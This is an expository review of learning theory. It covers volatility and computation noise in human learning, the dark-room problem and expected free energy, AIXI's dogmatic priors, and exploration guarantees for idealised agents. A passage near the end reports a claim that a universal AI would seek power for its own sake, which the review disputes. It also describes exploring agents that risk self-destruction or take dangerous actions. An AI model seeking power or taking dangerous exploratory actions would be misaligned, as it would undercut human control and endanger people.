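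Infants provide some evidence that people don't need instructions to register volatility. In *Volatility-driven learning in human infants* (2025), infants' pupils were larger when a Bayesian model estimated higher volatility, and their gaze before a target appeared followed the model's predictions in both stable and volatile periods. The best-fitting model settings implied that infants initially expected a stable world and then revised that expectation. But pupils also widen when people revise their beliefs for other reasons, so pupil size doesn't establish that infants estimate volatility itself.

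### Mistaking stochasticity for volatility

Pulcu and Browning made volatility and stochasticity harder to tell apart. Their 70 participants chose between two shapes on each trial, and each choice brought a win and a loss of up to £1. Over six blocks of 60 trials, the researchers varied the volatility and stochasticity of these amounts independently. They chose settings at which high volatility and high stochasticity produced a similar range of amounts, so participants could distinguish them only by the order of the outcomes.

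Participants chose the better shape on 71% of trials. Their learning rates rose with volatility, as they should, but did not consistently fall with stochasticity. When volatility was low, higher stochasticity raised their learning rates, which means they were learning from chance outcomes.

The researchers then looked for a damaged Bayesian model that made the same mistake. The intact model estimated both volatility and stochasticity, and it adjusted its learning rate correctly for the same outcomes. When the researchers removed its ability to track changes in stochasticity, it treated all uncertainty as volatility and overreacted far more than people did. Removing its ability to track changes in volatility made it learn more slowly when volatility rose, which people did not do. Making the model's estimates coarser did reproduce the mistake. The intact model assigned probabilities to many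 possible levels of volatility and stochasticity, and the researchers reduced the number of levels until the model's choices were as close as possible to each participant's. At the extreme, the model could distinguish only "high" from "low". To match people, it had to lose more detail about stochasticity than about volatility, and the coarse model often classed trials with high stochasticity as trials with high volatility.

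On this account, people respond rationally to a poor estimate. When Pulcu and Browning sorted the trials by the coarse model's estimates instead of the true settings, participants' learning rates rose with volatility and fell with stochasticity. The researchers had chosen the degree of coarseness to fit those same choices, which weakens this evidence. They therefore also looked at pupil size, which they had not used in the fitting. Participants' pupils were larger when the coarse model estimated high volatility or low stochasticity. Sorting by the true settings did not produce this pattern. But the coarse model's estimates explained only a little of the variation in pupil size beyond what the intact model's estimates explained, and only for stochasticity (p = 0.04).

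Differences in instructions may explain why people did so much better at catching beams. Pulcu and Browning didn't tell participants how the amounts would change. Foucault and colleagues suggest that some participants expected jumps, and that a stochastic environment would have repeatedly produced large errors that looked like jumps. They note that in another experiment, where participants knew that the hidden value shifted on every trial, learning rates did fall as stochasticity rose. Both explanations could be true, since a learner with a vague idea of the stochasticity is also more likely to mistake a fluke for a jump.

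### Computation noise in place of a volatility estimate

Inferring volatility takes a lot of computation. The learner has to keep a joint probability distribution over the state of the world, how fast it is changing and perhaps how fast that speed is changing, and revise it after every observation. Findling, Koechlin and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Computational learning noise in human decision-making* that people avoid most of this computation. Their model learner assumes the world is stable and infers only its current state, but it makes random errors as it updates its beliefs. The researchers found that this model performed as well as the optimal Bayesian model that infers volatility, and better explained people's behaviour in changing environments.

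*Antifragile control systems in neuronal processing* describes the 2021 version, in which these errors grow with the size of the change in belief. This resembles Weber's law in perception, by which people's errors in judging a quantity grow with the quantity. The internal imprecision, or *computation noise*, differs from stochasticity, which is a property of the observations.

Errors can help because a learner that believes the world is stable becomes far too certain. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the learner starts with even odds on which is better. Each payout from the left lever multiplies the odds in its favour by 4, so ten payouts make them about a million to one. If the levers then swap payout rates, each failure of the left lever divides those odds by 4. It takes ten failures to return to even odds and an eleventh to favour the right lever.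 In practice it takes longer, because the left lever still pays out 20% of the time.

Small random errors in the learner's calculation can make it readier to change its mind. At odds of a million to one, its belief in the left lever is 99.9999%. An error of two percentage points can't raise this above 100%, but it can lower it to 98%, where the odds are only 49 to 1. Three failures are then enough to bring the belief below 50%. Because errors near certainty can lower confidence much more than they can raise it, they reduce overconfidence on average.

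Errors of a constant size would also disturb the learner when nothing had changed. Errors that grow with the size of the update stay small in a stable period, because the learner roughly expects each outcome and its belief hardly moves. After a swap, failures begin to move the belief more, and the larger errors that result scatter it further. This makes the learner less committed to either lever when it needs to relearn which is better. Once it has settled on the new lever, its updates and errors shrink.

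An explicit assumption of volatility has a similar effect. A Bayesian learner that gives the levers a 2% chance of swapping before each trial can never start a trial more than 98% sure of either lever. The volatility-inferring model raises its estimate of the chance of a swap when surprises accumulate. The noisy learner's errors grow at about the same time, so it gets much of the benefit of a volatility estimate without calculating one.

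### Noisy networks that adapt to reversals

Experimenters can test whether noise causes the flexibility by using neural networks, where they can switch the noise off. In *Computation noise promotes zero-shot adaptation to uncertainty during decision-making*, Findling and Wyart (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which feed their previous activity back into each new step, to play a two-armed slot machine. One arm paid out 95% of the time and the other 5%, and these rates stayed fixed within each game. Some networks computed exactly, while others had random noise added to the activity of every unit. The researchers then froze the connections and tested the networks in games where the arms swapped payout rates halfway through, which had never happened in training.

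Both kinds of network had mastered the original game, but only the noisy ones adapted quickly to the swap. The exact networks detected that the rewards had stopped but mostly kept choosing the same arm. When Findling and Wyart switched off the noise in a trained noisy network, it took longer to reverse its choices. The noisy networks also learned at a higher rate in games where the arms swapped every 25 trials than in stable games. Each unit had independent noise of a fixed size, yet the noise in the whole network increased with the size of its updates, a pattern that emerged through training here but that Findling and colleagues had built into their learner.

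The benefit disappeared when the researchers trained networks on the changing game itself. Exact and noisy networks then did about equally well, and switching off the noise improved performance. So noise helps a network cope with a kind of change it has not experienced, but training on that change can make the noise unnecessary. Findling and Wyart also mention other simple mechanisms that adjust learning rates without noise, including certain ways of letting old evidence fade.

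They looked for the same benefit in 198 people who played a game with drifting rewards. A model with noise that grew with the size of the update fitted these people's choices better than one with constant noise or none. The people with the lowest estimated noise scored worse than those with a moderate amount, although they should have scored best if noise only did harm. But the study didn't manipulate noise, and the least noisy participants may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also estimated earlier that about 30% of the noise estimated with such models in people's choices comes from systematic biases.

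### Which layers noise can replace

The noisy learner of Findling and colleagues still uses Bayes' rule at its lowest layer to infer the current state of the world, but it has no layers that infer volatility. If the account is right, it rules out the upper layers of the hierarchical model but not the inference below them.

Findling and Wyart's second task suggests that noise can even support this kind of inference. They trained networks to choose between two actions using repeated examples of a single symbol, then tested them on sequences of different symbols, each of which pointed to one action with its own reliability. Exact networks used only the first symbol. Noisy networks weighted the symbols by reliability and chose correctly 87% of the time with five symbols, compared with 92% for the best possible Bayesian. The main pattern in their activity followed the Bayesian posterior. *Noise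 in Cognition* (2024) goes further, arguing that the brain approximates probabilistic inference by drawing random samples, so we should expect a Bayesian brain with limited resources to produce variable behaviour.

Later studies limit how much noise can explain. Noise could account for Pulcu and Browning's results, because a learner whose noise grows with its updates would also become noisier after a run of flukes and might learn too fast from them. The capture-the-beams results are harder to explain this way. If a learner tracks only the star's direction and its noise depends on the size of each update, nothing would make it react differently to the same error in the two environments, or keep the large paddle after an increase in scatter but soon give it up after a jump. If the instructions adjusted the amount of noise, the learner would still have to represent what it was told about the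 environment. Foucault and colleagues did not include a noisy learner of this kind among their models and leave such comparisons to later work, so this argument about how it would behave is untested.

Noise can probably replace the layer that decides how fast to learn, at least where the world switches between familiar states. It can't replace knowledge of what kind of change to expect, or the ability to tell whether the world has changed or observations have become less reliable. People may well rely on noise to help them adapt to changes nobody has described to them, and on explicit models when they know more.

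Accurate inference also doesn't guarantee good choices. To choose well between gambles, one should multiply the size of each reward by its probability. *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex* reviews experiments in which people and monkeys instead did something closer to adding the two when the probabilities were uncertain, and weighted them differently depending on volatility. A model of belief doesn't explain how they combined and weighted size and probability, however many layers it has.

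## The dark room: why an agent that minimises surprise explores

In the studies of changing environments, participants received a new observation on every trial without having to look for one. People and animals also seek out observations, and predictive processing seems to give them no reason to. If a brain works to reduce its prediction errors, a dark, silent, empty room should suit it perfectly, because nothing happens there and every prediction comes true. Yet most people would find a few hours in such a room dull and a few weeks unbearable. Critics call this conflict the dark-room problem.

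Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger, the obvious explanation for leaving a dark room, gives an agent no reason to go if its only aim is to reduce prediction error. The agent can correctly predict that it will grow hungrier and then die, an example they take from the philosopher Colin Klein.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates the question of why an agent that minimises surprise would avoid an empty environment from why it would explore new ones. An animal could leave the dark room for food and go back as soon as it had eaten, so explaining why it leaves doesn't explain curiosity.

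### Surprise relative to a model

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the *free-energy principle*, which holds that all living things act to keep their variational free energy low. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the puzzle in a written conversation. Friston answers that surprise exists only relative to a model. An observation's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, so the same room can surprise one creature and not another.

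Suppose an animal's model gives a dark, silent hour a probability of 1%, and divides the other 99% equally among twenty kinds of hour spent moving about and feeding outdoors. The animal can't tell which of the twenty will come next, so its life outdoors is much more varied than life in a dark room. But each kind of outdoor hour has a probability of about 5% and a surprise of 3.0 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm), while the dark hour has a surprise of 4.6 nats. An animal adapted to caves might give the dark hour a probability of 90%, and its surprise would then be only 0.1 nats. Such animals exist, and Friston accepts that they minimise surprise by staying in the dark. Evolution has given other animals models in which light, food and movement are probable.

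Thornton worries that this makes the principle compatible with almost anything, and imagines four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot tries to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier. Another expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third expects fine texture everywhere and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that selection would favour whichever robot had the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark objects that many kinds of animal live in the same woodland, and that the principle doesn't single out one as the best.

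### Priors that could explain any behaviour

Sun and Firestone turn Thornton's worry into a dilemma. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, then perhaps they dance because they predict that they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good. Either people don't have all these predictions, and the explanation is false, or theorists can add a prediction for every behaviour, and no behaviour could count against the theory. B. F. Skinner faced the same problem when he tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. He proposed that people who talk to themselves, with nobody there to reward them, are reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that self-reinforcement explained nothing because it could be used to explain any behaviour.

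Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply in *Controlled Optimism* that the predictions are not arbitrary. An organism expects adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and this *optimistic prediction* drives it to look for food. Whether it responds to a mismatch by changing the world or by revising the prediction depends on *precision*, the confidence that the model gives each prediction and each signal. In a hunger striker, for example, ideals temporarily have higher precision than signals from the stomach. Van de Cruys and colleagues maintain that the theory is testable because, once a researcher has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else the organism does must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. They add that everyday explanations can be circular too, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

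In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip that supplies nutrients and a thermostat that keeps the occupant comfortable. The room fulfils every bodily expectation, yet people would probably still leave. A theorist could explain this by adding optimistic predictions about seeing friends or going on hikes, but which predictions count as optimistic depends on what a person wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes the related point that, by this standard, an agent that sought out dark rooms would also be "optimistic".

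Pessimistic predictions are even harder to fit into this account. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight might take less cash to prevent it. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, this one should lead to more drinking.

Friston's reply removes the contradiction, because minimising surprise relative to a model doesn't require seeking the dark. But it explains a particular creature's behaviour only if researchers can discover the creature's priors without inferring them from that behaviour. Physiologists can do this for blood sugar and body temperature by measuring the range an animal survives. Nobody has a comparable way to establish a prior for hikes, and Van de Cruys and colleagues don't offer one.

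### Scoring a plan by what it would teach

Another reply does address curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that leaving the room may increase prediction error at first but reduce it in the long run, because the agent learns about its surroundings. An agent that plans ahead should therefore choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

The score has two parts, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derive as follows. Let x be the hidden state of the world and o the outcome the agent will observe. Q(x) is what the agent expects to believe about the state under a given plan before it sees the outcome, and Q(x | o) is what it would believe afterwards. C(o) is the probability of the outcome under its prior preferences. Expected free energy is

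G = average of [ln Q(x) − ln C(o, x)]

The average is over the states and outcomes that the agent predicts under the plan. C(o, x) is a deliberately biased version of the agent's model, in which preferred outcomes are probable. It equals C(o) × Q(x | o), the preference for the outcome times what the agent would believe after seeing it. Substituting this and separating the logarithms gives

G = −average of ln C(o) − average of [ln Q(x | o) − ln Q(x)]

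The average of ln C(o) measures how well the plan is likely to satisfy the agent's preferences. The other average is the *information gain*, the expected divergence of the agent's later belief from its earlier one. Both have a minus sign because a lower score is better.

### A maze with a cue

Suppose food is equally likely to be at the end of the left or right arm of a maze, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. Before looking at the cue, the agent gives each side a probability of ½. Afterwards, it gives the side with the food a probability of 1. The information gain is ln(1 ÷ ½) = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whichever side the cue shows.

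Entering an arm can be as informative as visiting the cue. If the agent finds the left arm empty, it knows that the food is on the right, so entering an arm is also worth 0.69 nats. The agent may also find food there, so if it looks only one move ahead and doesn't mind an empty arm, it has no reason to visit the cue.

The cue is more useful if the arms tell the agent less. Suppose the feeder in the correct arm releases food on only half of visits. An arm chosen at random then yields food a quarter of the time. Finding nothing lowers the probability that the food is in that arm only from ½ to ⅓, and the information gain from entering an arm falls to 0.22 nats. Suppose also that the agent's preferences make food more probable than any other outcome by some ratio, and let w be the natural logarithm of that ratio. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every move, the value of a move (−G)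 is 0.69 for the cue and 0.22 + w/4 for an arm:

| Preference for food over other outcomes | Value of the cue | Value of an arm | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (none) | 0.69 | 0.22 | Cue |
| 4 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | Cue |
| 20 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.96 | Arm |

This agent skips the cue and gambles on an arm when its preference for food exceeds about 7 to 1. Learning which of the two arms has the food is worth at most 0.69 nats, while the strength of the preference has no upper limit.

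Planning further ahead changes the result. Suppose the agent can enter only one arm, but has time to look at the cue first and then enter the arm it shows. This plan raises the chance of food from a quarter to a half, so a stronger preference for food now makes the cue more attractive. Even an agent with no interest in information for its own sake would go to the cue first.

However, *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard formulation, in which a plan is a fixed sequence of moves. "Cue, then left" yields food no more often than "left" alone, so the preference term gives the agent no reason to visit the cue. The information term does, and the agent can plan again once it has seen the cue, so in this case information gain partly makes up for a limited planner.

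Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how far ahead the agent looks, whether a day, a lifetime or longer. In the maze, planning one more move ahead reverses the effect of a strong preference for food, which supports their objection. Sun and Firestone also note that people reread poems they know well, and that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip, although neither is likely to improve later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster rides in detail. Where information gain can't account for a behaviour, a modeller has to explain it with the agent's prior preferences.

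### Prior preferences as desires

*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) assigns the two replies to the dark-room problem to different theories of motivation. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. A person ought to revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but has reason to change the world when it doesn't match a desire. Many predictive-processing theorists hope to explain action without desires. On the theory of optimistic predictions, a thirsty animal predicts that it is drinking and then acts to make the prediction true.

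Klein identified a problem with this. The prediction "I drink when I am thirsty" can cause drinking only if it persists through a long thirst, since the animal could otherwise remove the prediction error by abandoning the prediction. Yet an animal that learns the water is contaminated needs to revise the prediction at once. A theorist could build in exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts and hunger strikes, but the list would be almost endless, and it is hard to see how an animal could be born with it.

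Models that use expected free energy avoid the problem by storing preferences separately from beliefs about the world. One table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Another, B, gives the probability that an action will change one state into another, and C contains the preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue but finds blue wherever it goes. It updates A as it learns that its world is blue, but its preference for red, stored in C, stays the same. The agent then wants something it doesn't expect to see, as people often do. The separation also helps with the pessimistic drinker, who can predict a bad night while preferring a good one.

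C is formally a probability distribution, but it functions as a desire because it guides the choice of plans and doesn't change when the agent learns what its world is like. Junker and colleagues conclude that a theory containing only predictions can't explain all of action. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem, but the reason it gives is Friston's earlier reply that humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what C should contain, so the designer of an artificial agent has to choose its preferences.

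### Whether curiosity follows from minimising free energy

Seth and colleagues say that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and that nobody bolted it on. Three of the four (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley) reached a less comfortable conclusion in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. The usual argument is that living things must minimise free energy, so when the future is uncertain they must choose the plans that minimise the free energy they expect. But extending variational free energy into the future in the most direct way gives a different score:

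F = average of [ln Q(x | o) − ln C(o, x)]

The direct extension uses the agent's belief after the outcome, whereas expected free energy uses its belief before the outcome. Expected free energy equals the direct extension minus the information gain, so the agent seeks information because someone defined the score that way.

Millidge and colleagues argue that the direct extension discourages exploration because learning adds to the complexity term in variational free energy. The effect is milder in the maze with the biased model used above, where learning from the cue improves accuracy by as much as it adds to complexity, so only the preference term remains. An agent that used this score and looked one move ahead would ignore the cue and enter an arm if it preferred food even slightly.

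Millidge and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead choose the plan that minimises the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it prefers, including both hidden states and outcomes. This divergence contains the same information term, so it gives curiosity a principled basis. But it assumes that agents try to bring about the future they prefer, which goes beyond minimising surprise.

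Other theorists have looked for a basis in physics. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that an agent that responds deterministically to its environment, as large objects do in classical mechanics, is more likely to take courses of action with lower expected free energy. But they define the agent's preferences as the probabilities of what will happen to it given its history, averaged over everything it might do. By that definition, an animal that habitually sits in the dark prefers the dark. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) likewise concludes that the most likely paths of certain systems look as if they maximise information gain and minimise cost. These results describe how a system behaves, whatever goes on inside it, so they don't establish that a brain calculates expected free energy. They also don't answer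 Sun and Firestone's question about where a creature's preferences come from.

The mathematics is also less unified than it looks. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues write expected free energy as *risk* plus *ambiguity*. Risk is how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity is how uncertain observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight is reducing ambiguity, because observations there are clear. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried to derive four such formulations from a single definition. They succeeded in one setting, but it allows only preferences compatible with how the agent's model links states to observations, and nobody has justified its definition. They had a justification in another setting, but only two of the four formulations followed, and these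 did not include the division into information gain and preferences.

Curiosity therefore follows from the mathematics of expected free energy, as the theorists claim, but not from Bayesian inference or free-energy minimisation in general. A modeller has to add an interest in information or adopt a principle that includes one. Doing so is compatible with Bayes' rule and isn't unique to active inference. In 1956, the statistician D. V. Lindley proposed measuring experiments by their expected information gain.

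### What such an agent can be curious about

Information gain rewards an agent only for resolving uncertainty that its model already includes. The cue in the maze is worth 0.69 nats because the model already includes both possible food locations and a link between the cue and the food. In Da Costa and colleagues' formulation, the agent can also be curious about the links themselves, because it has beliefs about how likely each observation is in each state. Suppose it sees a lamp on the left but doesn't know whether a lamp marks the food or the empty arm. Seeing the lamp doesn't help it locate the food yet, but if it then enters an arm with a reliable feeder, it learns what the lamp means and can use the lamp to find food on later visits.

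Modellers can extend the score to include information about rival models, provided the agent already has those models. If the food is in a hidden compartment that none of its models includes, the agent won't expect any plan to teach it about the compartment. It might find the food by accident, but curiosity wouldn't lead it to look there.

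## A universal Bayesian agent that never explores

The agent in the maze could not look for a hidden compartment because none of its models included one. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent, AIXI, that gives a probability above zero to every computable environment, meaning every world whose behaviour some computer program could reproduce. Its hypotheses therefore include hidden compartments from the start. Only the weights of its prior can mislead it, but bad enough weights can stop it from ever exploring.

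### How AIXI decides whether to explore

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior favours simple environments. An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it, so a 30-bit environment gets about a thousandth of the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the updated weights, with later rewards counting for less. No computer could carry out this calculation exactly.

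AIXI has no separate drive to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that it explores when it expects what it learns to increase its later reward, and stops once it is certain enough. No other agent earns more reward on average across all environments, weighted by the prior, but AIXI can still do badly in a particular one.

Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Action B gives either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and the agent can't go back to A after choosing B. If the agent assigns probability p to B giving 1, B's expected reward is p per step, so the agent tries B only if p exceeds 0.5. If p is 0.4, it chooses A. A gives the same reward whether B gives 1 or 0, so after a million steps p is still 0.4. The agent never learns which reward B gives, although it has followed Bayes' rule and maximised expected reward throughout.

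The result changes if the agent can return to A. A failed try then costs only one step's reward, and the agent tries B if

p > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ)

where γ is how much each step's reward counts relative to the one before. This threshold is about 9% if γ is 0.9 and 1% if γ is 0.99, so a patient agent will test quite unlikely hypotheses. When B is irreversible, patience makes no difference and the threshold stays at 50%.

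Even when mistakes are reversible, a Bayesian agent can stop exploring too early. In an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B. B either starts to give a reward of 1 at some unknown step or never does, and the agent initially gives "never" a probability of ½. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B at the first step is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for always choosing A. But if the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that B will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries B again, even if B would have started giving rewards at step 101.

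### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. They consider a class of environments slightly wider than the class of computable environments, since a program need only approximate an environment's probabilities from below.

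A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history. A *universal mixture* is a weighted average of all the environments, with a prior that gives each a positive weight. The theorem states that for any computable policy π, universal mixture ξ and number ε above zero, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one after certain histories. These are the histories in which the agent has always followed π and ξ gives π an expected future reward above ε.

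The proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays 0 for ever from the first departure. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The mixture of ν and ξ still gives every environment a positive weight, because it contains ξ. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their posterior weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π yields no reward if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε) < ε. Following π is worth more than ε by assumption, so the agent never departs from it.

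If ε is 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that any departure would bring permanent zero reward. It will keep to any policy it expects to earn more than a tenth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter call a prior of this kind a *dogmatic prior*. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, when random guessing would get half right.

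Such an agent can still predict its own future very well. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth. But it remains ignorant about the actions it doesn't take. Time alone doesn't help an agent whose prior keeps it from making the relevant observations, although Safron expected enough time and observation to correct any inaccurate prior that is not zero.

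However, an agent ends up acting optimally if it considers only worlds in which it can always get from any state to any other and its planning horizon grows without limit. The belief that mistakes are permanent stops the agent from exploring, as in the choice between A and B.

Dogmatic priors are hard to rule out because it is hard to say what makes a prior reasonable. The length of an environment's shortest program depends on the programming language, and a dogmatic prior corresponds to an odd choice of language. For pure prediction, the choice matters little, because changing the language adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee doesn't carry over to AIXI, because AIXI's actions determine what evidence it gets. Requiring that the language be easy to translate into a standard one doesn't solve the problem, because the standard language must still be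 chosen, and the translation can be short if the dogma concerns a simple policy such as doing nothing.

### Making the agent explore

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, replaces the average over environments with a random draw. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If B has a 10% chance of being good, the agent tries it on about one draw in ten. Since A never provides evidence against B, the agent is certain to try B eventually.

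*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks to zero. This holds for every environment in a countable class, such as all the computable ones. But the agent is compared only with what it can still achieve. If B is irreversible and has a 10% chance of being good, the Thompson sampler ends up with nothing nine times out of ten. It then counts as optimal because no action could improve its position, even though an agent that always chose A would have kept earning 0.5.

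Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes in order to limit how much it loses compared with following the best policy from the start. With that assumption and some conditions on discounting, the average loss per step shrinks to zero, but the early losses can still be large. Suppose one machine always pays 0.95, and one of a hundred others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. A Thompson sampler would try about 50 of the others before finding the best one. Even if it wasted only one step on each, it would need almost a thousand more steps to recover the loss. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 would use the machine that pays 0.95.

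Another remedy is to reward information gain directly, as expected free energy does. A fixed bonus per unit of information isn't enough, because a more confident prior leaves less to learn. Trying B is expected to yield 0.33 nats of information if p is 10%, but only 0.008 if p is 0.1%. The agent BayesExp avoids this problem by exploring whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Its shortfall, averaged over all the steps so far, shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

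Later agents have stronger guarantees. *Inq*, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If its planning horizon is bounded, its shortfall itself shrinks to zero with probability 1. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the future reward of each action directly, without a model of its environment, and takes a random action at a small constant rate. Its shortfall eventually stays below any level the designer chooses, provided its hypotheses include the correct predictor for its own behaviour. The paper also cites an earlier proof that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of the maximum reward in every environment.

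### The danger of trying everything

Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent with such a guarantee ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to bring about its own destruction. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, if an agent's shortfall shrinks to zero in every computable environment, any given event will either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. The result follows by taking the event to be the agent's own destruction.

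The proof reverses the reasoning behind the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent gives up on a course of action after many failed tries. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more try brings maximal reward forever. To do well in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every failure. If each try has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will eventually be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable.

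Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, its reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and it hands over control less and less often. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a ten-by-ten grid where stepping into a trap brought a large penalty at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampler, and handed over control on about 7% of steps. But Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs, because the mentor protects it only while it explores.

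### Curiosity and empowerment

More recently, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) have argued in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI's way of choosing actions is equivalent to minimising expected free energy, and so already includes curiosity. They also link it to *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. They conclude that a universal agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

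The paper's argument doesn't remove the problem of dogmatic priors. It states that AIXI eventually acts optimally if the true environment has a nonzero prior, but this contradicts Leike and Hutter's theorem. The paper's convergence result concerns Self-AIXI, a variant that learns by predicting its own actions, and shows that its expected reward under the mixture converges to AIXI's. If that mixture is dogmatic, Self-AIXI's values will come to reflect the same dogma. The link to empowerment is also weaker than the title suggests. The derivation shows that Self-AIXI's policy converges to the optimal policy, but not that the optimal policy maximizes empowerment.

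Empowerment and curiosity can also lead to opposite actions. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes information gain as a drive toward exploration, and empowerment as a drive toward control. If choosing B is irreversible and leaves the agent with no further influence, an agent that sought only information would choose B to learn its reward, while one that sought only empowerment would stay with A to keep its options open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes the older view that a bad prior can prevent AIXI from ever acting optimally, and that adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling can help.

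### Bounded minds

The trap does not require an infinite hypothesis space. The choice between A and B needs only two hypotheses, and Leike and Hutter say their results apply to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general if the prior can have any weights. People can fall into the same trap, as did the adults who avoided every black block after a single loss in the task Gopnik described.

The trap's permanence depends on AIXI being an idealised agent that never acts by mistake. People's choices are noisy, so they sometimes do what they meant to avoid. Kim and Lee's agent suggests that a steady rate of random actions can be enough to correct a learner's beliefs if its hypotheses include the truth. People can also learn from someone else who takes the risk. Cohen and colleagues compare Mentee's position with childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover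 from most mistakes, and exploring might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck.

The proof that a thorough explorer destroys itself also depends on the idealisation, because it applies to agents that have unlimited time and can't rule out any computable environment. A person who sees zero probability that one more jump off a roof will bring permanent bliss has no reason to keep testing it. A limited hypothesis space therefore lets a mind avoid some dangerous experiments, though it also prevents some discoveries.

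## Learning a category for which the model has no slot

AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it is an idealisation. A model that runs on a computer or in a brain has a limited set of categories, and it will eventually encounter something that fits none of them. Some active-inference researchers have tried giving a model spare categories that start out empty.

### Spare slots for new animals

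In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that learns to recognise eight animals. Each animal is large or small, is grey or colourful, and has wings or gills. A sturgeon, for example, is large and grey with gills. The agent's model has eight slots. Each slot is a hypothesis about which animal is present, and it assigns a probability to each feature. These probabilities are close to 0 or 1 in a filled slot and all close to one half in an empty slot.

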